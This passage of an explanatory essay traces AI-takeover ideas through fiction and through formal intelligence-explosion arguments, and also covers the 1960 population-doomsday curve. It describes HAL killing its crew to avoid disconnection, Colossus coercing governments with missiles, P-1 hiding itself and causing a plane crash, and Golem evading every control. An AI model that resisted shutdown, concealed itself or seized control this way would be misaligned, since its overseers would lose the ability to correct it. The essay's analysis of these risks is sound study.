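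Nobody in the story controls the later machines or worries about controlling them, and Asimov doesn't explain why each machine passes its loyalty on to the next. One redesign every million years would add up to ten million redesigns over ten trillion years. If each redesign had a one in a million chance of losing the machine's loyalty, the chance of the loyalty surviving all of them would be about one in 22,000.

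### Two machines become one

At the start of D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), the President of the United States of North America deliberately hands control of the country's nuclear missiles to a computer inside the Rocky Mountains, built by a team under the scientist Charles Forbin. Once it is running, "no human being can touch Colossus", as Kirkus Reviews quotes from the novel. This is meant to make the country safer, because an enemy cannot frighten or sabotage such a machine, but it also prevents the machine's owners from correcting it.

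According to the novel's publisher, Hachette, Colossus soon processes data more than 100 times faster than Forbin's team expected. It then asks to communicate with Guardian, a similar Soviet computer.

1. Both governments agree. The machines begin with mathematics and are soon exchanging scientific theories beyond human knowledge, too fast for anyone to follow.
2. The two leaders fear for their military secrets and cut the connection.
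3. Each machine fires a missile at the other's country, and both refuse to shoot the missiles down until they can communicate again.
4. The leaders give in. The machines destroy the missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands of people.
5. Forbin and Guardian's creator plan to disable the warheads secretly during maintenance. Colossus detects the sabotage, detonates a warhead in its silo and has a Soviet missile fired at Los Angeles.

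Good had welcomed such a merger four years earlier as a possible route to world government. In both versions the American and Russian machines join and the two countries can no longer fight each other. But Good's oracles only give advice, which a government could reject at some disadvantage, while a government that rejects an order from Colossus loses a city. Good supposed that the United Nations would be in charge of the merged machine, but did not explain why the machine would remain an adviser. Cade's argument about rivalry, from the same year as the novel, suggests that governments would give their machines more than an advisory role.

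Jones's machine also does its job. In the 1970 film, which Strange Horizons quotes, Colossus announces that its objective of preventing war "is now attained". If the attack on Los Angeles kills 3 million people and a full nuclear war would kill 300 million, rule by Colossus leads to fewer deaths on average than doing without it when the chance of such a war is above 1 percent. The number of deaths is therefore not a decisive objection to Colossus. A better objection is that people can never dismiss it, even if it turns out to be wrong about what is good for them. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Colossus, the Forbin Project* takes the film's message to be that it is better to be "human and idiotic".

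Near the end of the novel, Colossus assures Forbin that people will come to respect and even love it. Good had predicted much the same in 1965, writing in a passage quoted by Barrat that such machines would be "feared and respected, and perhaps even loved". Jones later softened towards his machine. At the end of the third book, published in 1977, Colossus stays on as humanity's guardian until people have learned enough to guard themselves, according to EBSCO's *The Colossus Trilogy*.

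The plot shows that machine rule is conceivable and that each step can follow from the one before without magic or unusual stupidity, but it can't show how likely any of this is. If each of the five steps had an 80 percent chance of following from the last, the whole sequence would have about a 33 percent chance. Readers find a detailed story more convincing, even though each added detail makes it less probable. But other sequences could also lead to machine rule, so the low probability of one plot doesn't make that outcome unlikely.

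### HAL and P-1

I. J. Good was a consultant on Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. HAL has power over the crew because they depend on it for everything, including the life support of three colleagues in hibernation. When HAL reports a fault that the two astronauts who are awake cannot find, they discuss disconnecting HAL, and it reads their lips. It kills one of them outside the ship, then the three in hibernation. The survivor, Dave Bowman, forces his way back in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's memory units by hand.

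In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Bowman barely manages to switch HAL off. He succeeds because HAL's memory is in one room and HAL has no robots or human helpers to keep him out. HAL is also not an ultraintelligent machine, since it never designs anything better than itself. But HAL says it is resisting because the mission is too important for the astronauts to put at risk. A machine could resist for this reason without valuing its own existence, because it cannot complete a task once it is off.

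Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) is about P-1, a program that spreads across many computers. Gregory Burgess, a student, writes it to break into computers over telephone lines, take some of their storage and avoid detection. It remembers failed attempts and improves its methods. Kirkus Reviews reports that it takes over 114 systems on its first day. Burgess sends a second program to kill it, and when he hears nothing more, he assumes it worked. Three years later P-1 contacts him in fluent English. By then it controls some 20,000 computers, almost all the computers in the United States.

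By then P-1 has been rewriting its own program to make it more efficient, as SF Potpourri's *1977 near-future thriller still relevant in 2014* (2014) notes. But it has almost run out of computers to take over, and its next advance requires a new kind of memory. P-1 can program but still needs people to make things, so it gives Burgess money to set up a company and develop the memory. It also learns to use people and to get rid of them. When it judges a naval investigator to be dangerous, it falsifies a flight controller's screen so that the investigator's plane crashes. Soldiers eventually attack the secure site where P-1 is based, and P-1 sets off explosives that destroy the computers there. Months later a terminal in Burgess's old university prints a message in Pig Latin telling his widow to "cool it".

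*AI Risk & Opportunity* credits the novel with an early version of what later writers called convergent instrumental goals. These are aims, such as survival and acquiring resources, that help with almost any other aim. P-1 is an imperfect example, because Burgess programmed it from the start to seek storage and escape notice. HAL is a better one, because nobody made survival its purpose. Ryan adds the problem of concealment, since Burgess believes P-1 is already dead and so has no chance to decide whether to stop it.

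### A machine with no ambition

Stanisław Lem published the first part of *Golem XIV* in Polish in 1973 and the complete book in 1981. It consists of lectures by a computer, with introductory and closing pieces by the people around it. The English translation, in the collection *Imaginary Magnitude*, begins with a future history of the arms race. The Pentagon wants a machine to direct American strategy. People cannot design a machine cleverer than themselves, so they let successive versions evolve inside a federal computer network at night. Sixty-five generations take barely a decade, or about eight weeks each.

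Lem's fictional expert, an anonymous author from the military side, explains why such a process needs a minimum starting level by comparing it to a nuclear chain reaction. Whether the reaction grows or dies out depends on how many new fissions each fission causes on average. If 1,000 fissions each cause 0.9 more, about 5 are left after fifty rounds. If they each cause 1.1, there are about 117,000. Similarly, a machine below the threshold will never perfect itself. This threshold is close to von Neumann's "critical size" for automata. Lem's expert is no more specific than von Neumann about where it lies, and says that he cannot go into details.

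The builders try to make obedience a basic drive in the machine, like the sexual urge in people, instead of teaching it an ethical code. A professor warns that a computer unable to defy such a command directly may find a way around it, and officials set out to discredit him. Golem XII then assesses a general's intelligence and refuses to work with him. Its replacement, Golem XIV, announces that it has no interest in American supremacy, and threats to dismantle it make no difference. A still more powerful machine, Honest Annie, stops answering anyone. The country has spent $276 billion on "a set of luminal philosophers" (the machines run on light).

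The scientist who writes the foreword thinks people are safe because Golem does not care about power. But the anonymous author points out that Golem gradually became its own builder without telling anyone, and defeated every means of control. Its makers have therefore failed as completely as Forbin did. They survive because Golem's main desire happens to be to satisfy its curiosity.

That is less reassuring than the foreword suggests, because a curious machine also needs electricity and protection. Golem has both because armed guards refuse to let anyone demolish it, sympathetic congressmen intervene, and MIT gives it a home. Without this help, it might have had a reason to seek power after all. Lem also warned readers to take the story of Golem's parting from humanity "with tongue in cheek".

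His satire of the arms race may be more realistic. The CIA hears nothing about a Russian supercomputer and concludes that the Russians must be hiding one. When Soviet scientists deny that it exists, officials treat the denial as a smokescreen. The kind of race Cade feared therefore needs only one competitor, as long as that competitor believes there is another. The Russian machine may not exist, but a bestselling author predicts that it will make a secret pact with the American one and that the two will rule as an "electronic duumvirate", a version of the merger that Good welcomed and Jones dreaded.

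### Did the fear come from fiction?

If the essayists had taken their worries from novels, the novels should have come first. The table compares the dates of the works discussed so far and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which robots destroy almost all of humanity.

| Idea | Essay or lecture | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Machines displace people | Butler, 1863 | Čapek, 1921 |
| Machines do harm by obeying | Wiener, 1949 (rejected drafts) | Williamson, 1947 |
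| Machines design better machines | Good, 1958 | Asimov, 1956 |
| Rival countries' machines merge | Good, 1962 | Jones, 1966 |
| National rivalry puts machines in power | Cade, 1966 | Jones, 1966 |
| A machine acts to prevent its own shutdown | Good, 1970 | *2001*, 1968 |

Neither column is consistently earlier. The dates rule out some borrowing, since Good cannot have taken his 1962 idea of a merger from a 1966 novel. But even when a story came first, the dates don't prove that an essayist borrowed from it, because the essayist may not have known it.

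Good knew some science fiction, since he had replied to the story about a machine that refused to design its successor. His "deus ex machina" also had precedents in fiction. *The computer in science fiction* traces the theme to a 1950s story by Fredric Brown, "Answer", in which people ask a computer whether there is a god and it replies that there is now. Good's warning about the off switch, which *AI Risk & Opportunity* reproduces, could almost be the plot of a story. In it, the machine recommends well-paid operators who are too old to worry about losing their jobs, replaces them with robots, and has its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

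*Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a survey of the period's stories about computers, found that machines turning on people no longer seemed to be a major theme, perhaps because computers, unlike robots, usually cannot move about. But a computer that cannot move can still be dangerous, as Colossus is through its missiles and P-1 through its access to telephone lines.

Where an author first met an idea doesn't affect whether the argument for it is sound, but it does matter when people cite the number of worried experts as evidence. If a thousand people fear superintelligent machines because they saw the same film, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the film itself. Turing and Wiener, however, argued from machines' ability to learn, and Wiener could point to Samuel's program.

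## Could growth curves give a date for the turning point?

The essayists and novelists could not calculate when machines would overtake people, and Good's date of 1978 was a guess. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, did calculate a date for a turning point in human affairs, although machines played no part in it. In *Doomsday*, they fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity late in 2026. Their title gives the day as Friday, 13 November.

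Heinz von Foerster was a physicist from Vienna who worked on cybernetics, and Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students. Their curve had an equation, which Ulam's remark about a "singularity" lacked, and a reason for growth to speed itself up. Later writers applied similar reasoning to machines. The date has now passed, so the prediction can be used to test the method.

### Why more people might grow faster

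Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth. As fruit flies multiply in a milk bottle, each fly competes with more rivals, and the population levels off along the S-shaped curve that Price expected for science.

Von Foerster and colleagues thought people might be different because they can communicate. Animals that cannot communicate compete with one another, so one animal's gain is more or less another's loss. People can form coalitions, and in the extreme case the whole population acts as a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition has more skills to draw on, so it may protect its members better and raise their standard of living. The growth rate would then rise with the number of people instead of falling.

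The consequence takes only a few lines to derive. Let N be the population and a its growth rate, so that dN/dt = aN. If a is constant, the solution is the exponential curve of Price's journals, which is finite at every date. Now let a be proportional to N, so that a = N/C for some constant C. Then

dN/dt = N²/C.

To solve this, look at 1/N instead of N:

d(1/N)/dt = −(1/N²) × dN/dt = −1/C.

So 1/N falls by the same amount every year, which makes its graph a straight line sloping down. Such a line must hit zero at some date, t_s, and when 1/N is zero, N is infinite. The population is therefore

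N = C/(t_s − t),

a hyperbola. It doubles each time the remaining time halves. If 80 years remain, the next doubling takes 40 years, the one after that 20, then 10, and infinitely many doublings fit into the 80 years.

The paper used a slightly more general rule, in which a is proportional to N^(1/k). The solution is N = K/(t_s − t)^k, and the simple case above has k = 1. Every positive value of k makes N infinite at a finite date. Once the three had chosen this rule, doomsday was guaranteed, and the population data determined only its date. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026), the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse likewise argued in November 2026 that the way someone builds a model limits in advance what results it can produce, and that von Foerster exploited this to get a striking result.

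### The fit and the joke

Von Foerster and colleagues found 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, after discarding any that seemed to be copies of others. They chose the three constants that made the squared errors as small as possible. The date came out at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, K at 1.79 × 10¹¹ and k at 0.990. With t as the year, the formula is

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

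The formula's typical error was about 7 percent, which is good for an equation with three constants covering twenty centuries. The choice of day was a joke. Kosmo's *Freitag, der 13* (2026) explains that von Foerster picked a Friday the 13th within the margin of error that was also his birthday. This didn't make the date less accurate, since 0.87 of the way through a year is the middle of November.

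The paper claims that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These margins are measured from the paper's own fitted date. They suggest that the estimate was converging, but not that anything would happen on that date.

The three also said that they were extrapolating only 4 percent beyond their last observation. That is true in years since Christ, but over that period their formula takes the population from fewer than 3 billion to infinity. One day before the end of that period, it gives about 62 trillion people, each with 2.2 square metres of land.

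The paper's most famous line is therefore that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death". It argued that technology had always kept up with the need for food and would do so for at least three more generations. It proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. In 1960 this would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family.

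The date was conditional, since the paper's subtitle says that population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has for two millennia. The press paid less attention to this condition, as Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) shows. The paper also said that nobody would starve, but in 1963 a witness from the chemical industry told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the equation showed why farmers needed pesticides, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

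### The objections of 1961

Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* reports that the demographer Ansley Coale wrote to *Science* in 1961 that most demographers had taken the whole paper as a joke, and that the theory could not survive scrutiny. Other letters called it "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". The three replied that they had wanted to show that human population growth does not depend simply on fertility and mortality, as a fruit fly population's might. They added that if Coale was still confused, he could ask a physicist to help him with the equations.

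In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists a reply from April 1962 titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". A projection is what follows from an assumption, while a forecast also includes the claim that the assumption will hold. The subtitle of the 1960 paper is a projection in this sense, so pointing out that the world will not end does not refute it.

The reply to Coale is a poor defence of the mechanism, however. The world's population changes only through births and deaths, so cooperation has to work through one or the other, and both have limits. Demographers pointed out that a pregnancy alone takes nine months, but growth reaches its limit much earlier than that suggests. Even countries with very high birth rates have had only about 50 births a year per 1,000 people, so with no deaths at all they would grow by 5 percent a year. On the fitted curve,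 the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which passes 5 percent in about 2007. Coale could therefore know that the curve would fail by then without waiting for sixty years of new data.

### Ahead of schedule, then far behind

For a long time the data seemed to be on von Foerster's side. The table applies the formula to the middle of each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
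|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

In 1975 the mathematician James Serrin asked in *Science* "Is Doomsday on Target?", and in 1987 Stuart Umpleby of George Washington University answered, in effect, with a note called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population was indeed larger than the formula predicted, by about 12 percent in 1974 and about 6 percent in 1987. According to SciTechDaily, the equation did better in the 1970s and 1980s than most demographers.

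Population fell below the curve about halfway between the paper's publication and doomsday. SciTechDaily puts the change at around 1993, while Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds population still ahead of the curve in 1994. The two accounts differ little, because the formula and the actual count were both about 5.6 billion at the end of 1993. Willms concluded that by 2010 the data no longer supported the model.

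But the mechanism had failed long before population totals stopped fitting the curve. World population growth peaked at about 2.3 percent a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). The curve's growth rate that year was only 1.6 percent, so population gained a lead over it. The curve's rate kept rising and reached 2.3 percent in about 1984, but by then actual growth had been slowing for two decades, and population lost its lead. A comparison of totals in 1987 would have made the theory look successful, although the acceleration it was supposed to explain had stopped more than twenty years earlier. Growth rates are therefore a much better early test of such a curve than totals.

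Doubling times show the break most simply. World population took about 127 years to grow from one billion around 1800 to two billion in 1927, then 47 years to reach four billion in 1974. On a hyperbola, the next doubling should have taken about half as long as that, but population did not reach eight billion until 2022, 48 years later.

### Why it happened

The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". In the same article, the economic demographer Dean Spears explains that the population had grown because better food, sanitation and medicine kept more children alive, not because people were having many more of them.

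Growth of this kind cannot accelerate forever. In a country with 40 births and 40 deaths a year per 1,000 people, growth rises from zero to 3 percent if deaths fall to 10. A graph of population alone would make it look as though a larger population causes faster growth. But deaths can fall by at most 10 more, and parents tend to have fewer children once they can expect them to live. If births then fall to 20, growth drops to 1 percent.

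The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, almost exactly the cut that von Foerster wanted. SciTechDaily gives the paper's warning too much credit when it describes this as the world beginning to do what the paper had recommended. Some governments tried to act as a peoplo-stat, with forced sterilisation in India in the 1970s and the one-child policy in China, but Spears thinks birth rates would probably have fallen without the coercion. They fell almost everywhere, including in countries that had no such policies.

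On 13 November 2026, the world had about 8.3 billion people. The economist Javier Birchenall thinks the mathematics was valid and the mistake was to treat a temporary demographic change as a timeless law, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. His criticism also applies to other growth curves.

### New fits, new dates

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the curve with figures up to 2023. He too found a hyperbola, this one reaching infinity in 2030, but it fits the data only from about 1700. Before that, population followed a slower curve that would not have reached infinity until 3130. On these estimates, Elizabeth I would have missed the date by some 1,100 years, not 110, if she had extrapolated the curve of her time.

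Yakovenko also acknowledges that the data fix the date only loosely. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette had earlier fitted curves with dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 to figures up to 2000. All three fitted reasonably well, because a small change in the exponent k compensates for a ten-year change in the date. Yakovenko could rule out 2040 and 2050 only by adding data from after 2000 and assuming a particular shape for the slowdown. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) gives 2037 instead, and shows population departing from its curve as early as 1950. Von Foerster's margin of 5.5 years was therefore far too narrow. It allowed for scatter in the estimates but assumed that the formula was right.

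Yakovenko dates the departure from the hyperbola to after 2000. But with his constants, the hyperbola gives more than 8.5 billion people for 2000, when there were 6.2 billion, so the departure must have begun earlier. On a hyperbola, the time population would take to grow by a factor of about 2.7 at its current rate equals the time left until the curve reaches infinity, so it shrinks as that date approaches. To explain the departure, he suggests that this time cannot shrink much below a human lifetime, since people have to be born, grow up and have children.

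He then replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. The United Nations expects the peak in the 2080s, at about 10.3 billion. The world has probably passed Yakovenko's maximum already, though he used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower than the UN's. The fall is even harder to believe, because it would mean a net loss of about 75 million people a year, while only some 60 million now die each year. Deaths will increase as populations age, but such a steep decline would still require hardly any births. The formula is symmetrical about its peak, but nothing about how people have children requires the fall to mirror the rise.

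### Machines in place of children

Researchers who met in Vienna on the predicted day mostly laughed at the forecast, but many of them were thinking about artificial intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026). The essayist Scott Alexander had already connected the forecast to artificial intelligence in an April 2019 essay, which is available as a recording from SSC Podcast (2019). He labelled the essay "very speculative" and credited most of its good ideas to a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

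In Alexander's version of the mechanism, invention takes the place of von Foerster's cooperation. Every person has some chance of making a discovery, so more people make more discoveries. Discoveries produce more food, and for most of history more food led to more children, some of whom made discoveries in turn. That changed in the twentieth century, when richer parents had fewer children and the extra wealth went into machinery, which could plough fields but could not invent anything. Alexander thinks this is why the world economy, whose doubling time had been shrinking for thousands of years, stopped accelerating at around the same time as population.

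A pair of equations that Yakovenko uses makes the loop precise. Let F stand for knowledge and technology, and let A and B be constants:

dN/dt = FN/A and dF/dt = NF/B.

Knowledge and population each make the other grow faster. Dividing the second equation by the first gives dF/dN = A/B, so F rises linearly with N. The population's growth rate, F/A, therefore also rises with N, and the result is close to von Foerster's hyperbola. If N stays fixed, as it eventually might if births fall, the second equation gives ordinary exponential growth, with knowledge increasing by the same percentage every year.

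Alexander conjectured that machines able to do research could restore the feedback loop, because money would buy researchers directly, without anyone having to raise them. Suppose that the number of machine researchers is mF, because a more advanced economy can afford more of them, and that they come to far outnumber the human ones. Then dF/dt is approximately mF²/B, which is the hyperbolic equation again, with knowledge in place of population. Unlike Good's argument, this one does not require machines much cleverer than people, only a great many of them. Alexander did not expect growth to become literally infinite, since some other bottleneck would eventually limit it.

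No population curve can date this second explosion, because the date would depend on m, the number of machine researchers that a given level of technology can support, and two thousand years of census estimates contain no information about m. Researchers now try to measure more directly how much AI speeds up research.

The conjecture also assumes that ideas drove the earlier acceleration. Yakovenko attributes the change of pace around 1700 to fossil fuels, and finds that carbon dioxide in the air rose linearly with population for the next three centuries. This cannot settle the matter, because a larger population burns more fuel whatever caused it to grow, and the steam engine was itself an idea. But if cheap energy caused most of the acceleration, extra researchers would restore less of the growth than Alexander hopes.

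Price's journal counts are evidence against the theory too. Between 1700 and 1960 the world's population grew about fivefold. In the equations above, the growth rate of knowledge is N/B, so it should also have grown fivefold. If journals doubled every fifteen years in 1960, they should have taken about 75 years to double in 1700. Price found that they doubled about every fifteen years throughout the period. This doesn't refute the theory, because a count of journals is a crude measure of knowledge and most people in 1700 had no chance to do science. But the best record of scientific output available in 1960 doesn't show the acceleration that the theory predicts.

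Discoveries may also get harder to make. On Lem's figures, doubling them takes eight times as many researchers. If doubling the discoveries only doubles what a civilisation can spend on machines, it can afford twice as many machine researchers but needs eight times as many to double discoveries again, so each round of the loop is slower than the last. For the loop to keep speeding up, machines would have to become cheaper much faster than discoveries become harder.

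## How did later writers turn the speculation into a formal argument?

Alexander's loop keeps speeding up only if machine researchers become cheaper faster than discoveries become harder. Good's 1965 argument depended on a similar balance between each new machine's skill and the difficulty of the next improvement, but he did not examine this balance. Later writers gave his idea a popular name, broke it into premises and eventually wrote equations for it.

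### How the idea travelled

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls Good's monograph largely unappreciated in its day. He reports that people later discussed the idea mainly on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops outside universities, and suggests that its speculative flavour put academics off.

Good's 1970 paper, in which he warned about the off switch and proposed an association, had even less influence. It was briefly famous because Good let slip some details of his secret wartime work with Turing. The first article to cite it for its discussion of superintelligence was apparently a survey by Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012).

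The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge used the word "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article. Ten years later, at a symposium sponsored by NASA, he quoted Ulam's report of von Neumann's remark and Good's paragraph about the intelligence explosion. Vinge wrote that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", which is close to what Lukasiewicz had feared.

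Vinge did not think von Neumann had predicted Good's machine, though readers who see the two quotations together can easily suppose that he had. Vinge also widened the idea by suggesting that superhuman intelligence might come from a computer, a large network and its users, very close links between people and computers, or biology. Like Ashby and Licklider, he had high hopes for amplifying human intelligence, which he thought was probably easier than building a mind from nothing. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

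### Three meanings of one word

Chalmers distinguishes three uses of "singularity".

- In the loose sense, it means ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. Ulam's sentence fits this sense.
- In the moderate sense, it means Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines. Chalmers treats this as the core meaning.
- In the strict sense, it means that speed and intelligence become infinite at a finite date, as population does on von Foerster's curve.

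Evidence for one of these senses may not support another. Decades of steadily faster computer chips support the loose sense, but people designed those chips, so they don't show that a machine could take over the design work. A proof that nothing physical can become infinite would rule out the strict sense but not Good's explosion.

In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described how computer speed could become infinite in a finite time. He assumed that computers double in speed every two years, and that human-level machines running on those computers take over the design work. Each doubling would still take the machines two years of their own working time, but those two years would take half as much calendar time whenever their speed doubled. Successive doublings would therefore take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on. These times add up to four years, by which point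 there would have been infinitely many doublings.

Chalmers supposes that each new machine is also 10 percent more intelligent. A hundredfold rise in intelligence then takes 49 generations, and the last would have to be completed in about a fifth of a microsecond, during which light travels less than 70 metres. Nobody could design, make and switch on a processor in that time. Chalmers accepts that physics would stop the process at some point, but sees no reason to think it would stop near the human level.

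### From AI to AI++

Chalmers sets up his argument with three levels of ability. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. The argument is then:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
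3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters", which covers anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. This condition and the loose timescales make the conclusion much easier to defend than Good's forecast for the twentieth century. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

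Good had combined the first two premises into one, that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, but they need different support. For the first, Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He also argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so denying that the simulation would be conscious does not refute the premise.

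Whether the second premise holds depends on how people create human-level intelligence. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if someone can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, since people cannot make their children more intelligent by getting better at it. Brain simulation has the same limitation, because even a perfect copy of an ordinary brain is only as intelligent as the original. Programs that learn are more promising, since programmers can usually improve a learning method or run it for longer. Good had assumed something similar when he guessed that going from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost.

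Chalmers's third premise depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its designer can design a successor at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself. Good left out this assumption when he moved from one better machine to an intelligence explosion. The thesis doesn't have to hold forever, because if a hundredfold increase counts as superintelligence, 49 steps of 10 percent are enough.

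If it fails, Chalmers writes, a gain of 10 percent might lead to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Even if that series never ended, the gains would compound to only about 21 percent.

His main evidence for proportionality is that small differences between people seem to have large effects on what they design. Turing helped bring about the computer, he notes, while an average person would have designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing and could not have designed a computer. Both replies seem right, and one early success cannot show that proportionality will hold for 49 generations in a row.

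Good had also treated machine design as one of an ultraintelligent machine's many abilities. Chalmers restates the argument without assuming that "intelligence" is a single thing. His version needs only some particular skill, such as programming, to improve the ability to create better programmers, and the skills people care about to rise along with it. Whether they would is a separate question for each skill, since a machine might become a superb programmer without becoming much better at making peace. Chalmers answers that a good enough designer could build a different machine for peacemaking.

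Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Chalmers claims only that it would follow if there were no defeaters, which he divides into two kinds. Circumstances such as war or an energy shortage might prevent the next step, or those able to take it might not want to. He considers lack of motivation the more likely obstacle, since people might ban the research or machines might decide that successors were not in their interest. Good had met the latter possibility in the story about the machine that feared for its job. When Chalmers raised a possible ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they generally thought the American government would not impose one, because a foreign power might then develop the technology first. In 1966, Cade had expected governments to reason this way.

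In 2012, Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on the article and was mildly disappointed that none of them focused on the proportionality thesis. Other writers who did focus on it were mostly working on how large the gains would be, a question he had left open.

### Returns on intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks what return a machine would get from investing its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. He illustrates the question with a nuclear reactor, much as Lem's fictional expert had done, and writes k for the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to.

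He also uses the reactor to show how delay affects the speed of growth. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons appear late, when the products of earlier fissions break down. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give a k of 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same return per generation can produce growth at speeds that differ by a factor of 1,200. Good had not specified the return or the time between generations.

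Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes for machine intelligence. If k is below 1, the result is a "fizzle". In many computing problems, each equal step of progress takes ten times the effort of the last, so improvement might grow only as the logarithm of the work done. With base-10 logarithms, a million units of work produce 6 units of improvement, and reinvesting those 6 adds less than three millionths of a unit. If k is slightly above 1, the result is a "combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up the economy. If k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly, a single machine quickly gets far ahead of everyone.

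Yudkowsky defends the last outcome with the history of human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so better brains did not become drastically harder to produce. People have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, but a machine could do the equivalent. He admits that his summary of evolution is incredibly oversimplified. Evolutionary history also reflects how hard it was for natural selection to improve intelligence, which may differ greatly from how hard it would be for a machine.

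The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky online in late 2008, argues that growth would be gradual and widely spread. He regards intelligence as an average over a very large number of mental tasks, each of which relies on many separate modules, so he sees no single place to improve it. To surpass the world, a project would have to improve thousands of modules faster than everyone else combined, while the others shared and sold their improvements to one another. He compares such a project to a blacksmith in the year 1000 who hopes to forge "industry" in his workshop.

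Arithmetic supports Hanson up to a point. Suppose a project has a thousandth of the world's research capacity. If everyone's capacity doubles at the same speed, its share stays at a thousandth, however fast that is. To catch up with the rest of the world, it needs about ten more doublings than everyone else. If it doubles every month while the others double every year, it catches up in about eleven months. So Hanson's case depends on whether a leading project can keep its improvements to itself and still pay for them. If better software makes it easier to write better software, a secret advantage could compound, but the project would also lose its customers by keeping the software secret.

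Hanson's alternative is more gradual, but still fast. Yudkowsky reports that Hanson predicted an economy that doubles in between a month and a year. If it doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Good's explosion only had to be far faster than any earlier progress in science, so it might easily happen in Hanson's world, but no single machine would control it.

### Bostrom's formula

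In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the balance that Good had left out as a fraction. If I is a system's intelligence, O the effort that people and machines apply to improving it, weighted by quality, and R its resistance to improvement, then

dI/dt = O/R.

Bostrom calls O "optimization power" and R "recalcitrance". If a system does all its own design work, O equals its intelligence, I. If such a system starts at 100 points and R stays constant at 10, it gains 10 points in the first year. The yearly gain then rises with I, because a better system applies more effort. If R is instead always I/10, the extra difficulty cancels out the extra effort, and the system gains 10 points every year.

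| Year | Intelligence with constant resistance | Intelligence with rising resistance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 259 | 200 |
| 20 | 673 | 300 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 600 |

If resistance stays constant, intelligence grows by 10 percent every year, the same exponential pattern as Price's journals. If resistance rises, annual growth falls from 10 percent to less than 2 percent within fifty years even though the machine is still improving itself, so self-improvement alone is not enough for an explosion.

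Bostrom derives an intelligence explosion by assuming that resistance to improvement falls as intelligence rises. He supposes that people's steady efforts double a system's ability every 18 months, roughly in line with the history of computer hardware and software, and that the system then begins to contribute to its own improvement. According to Thorstad, intelligence under these assumptions doubles in 7.5 months, grows about a thousandfold in 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

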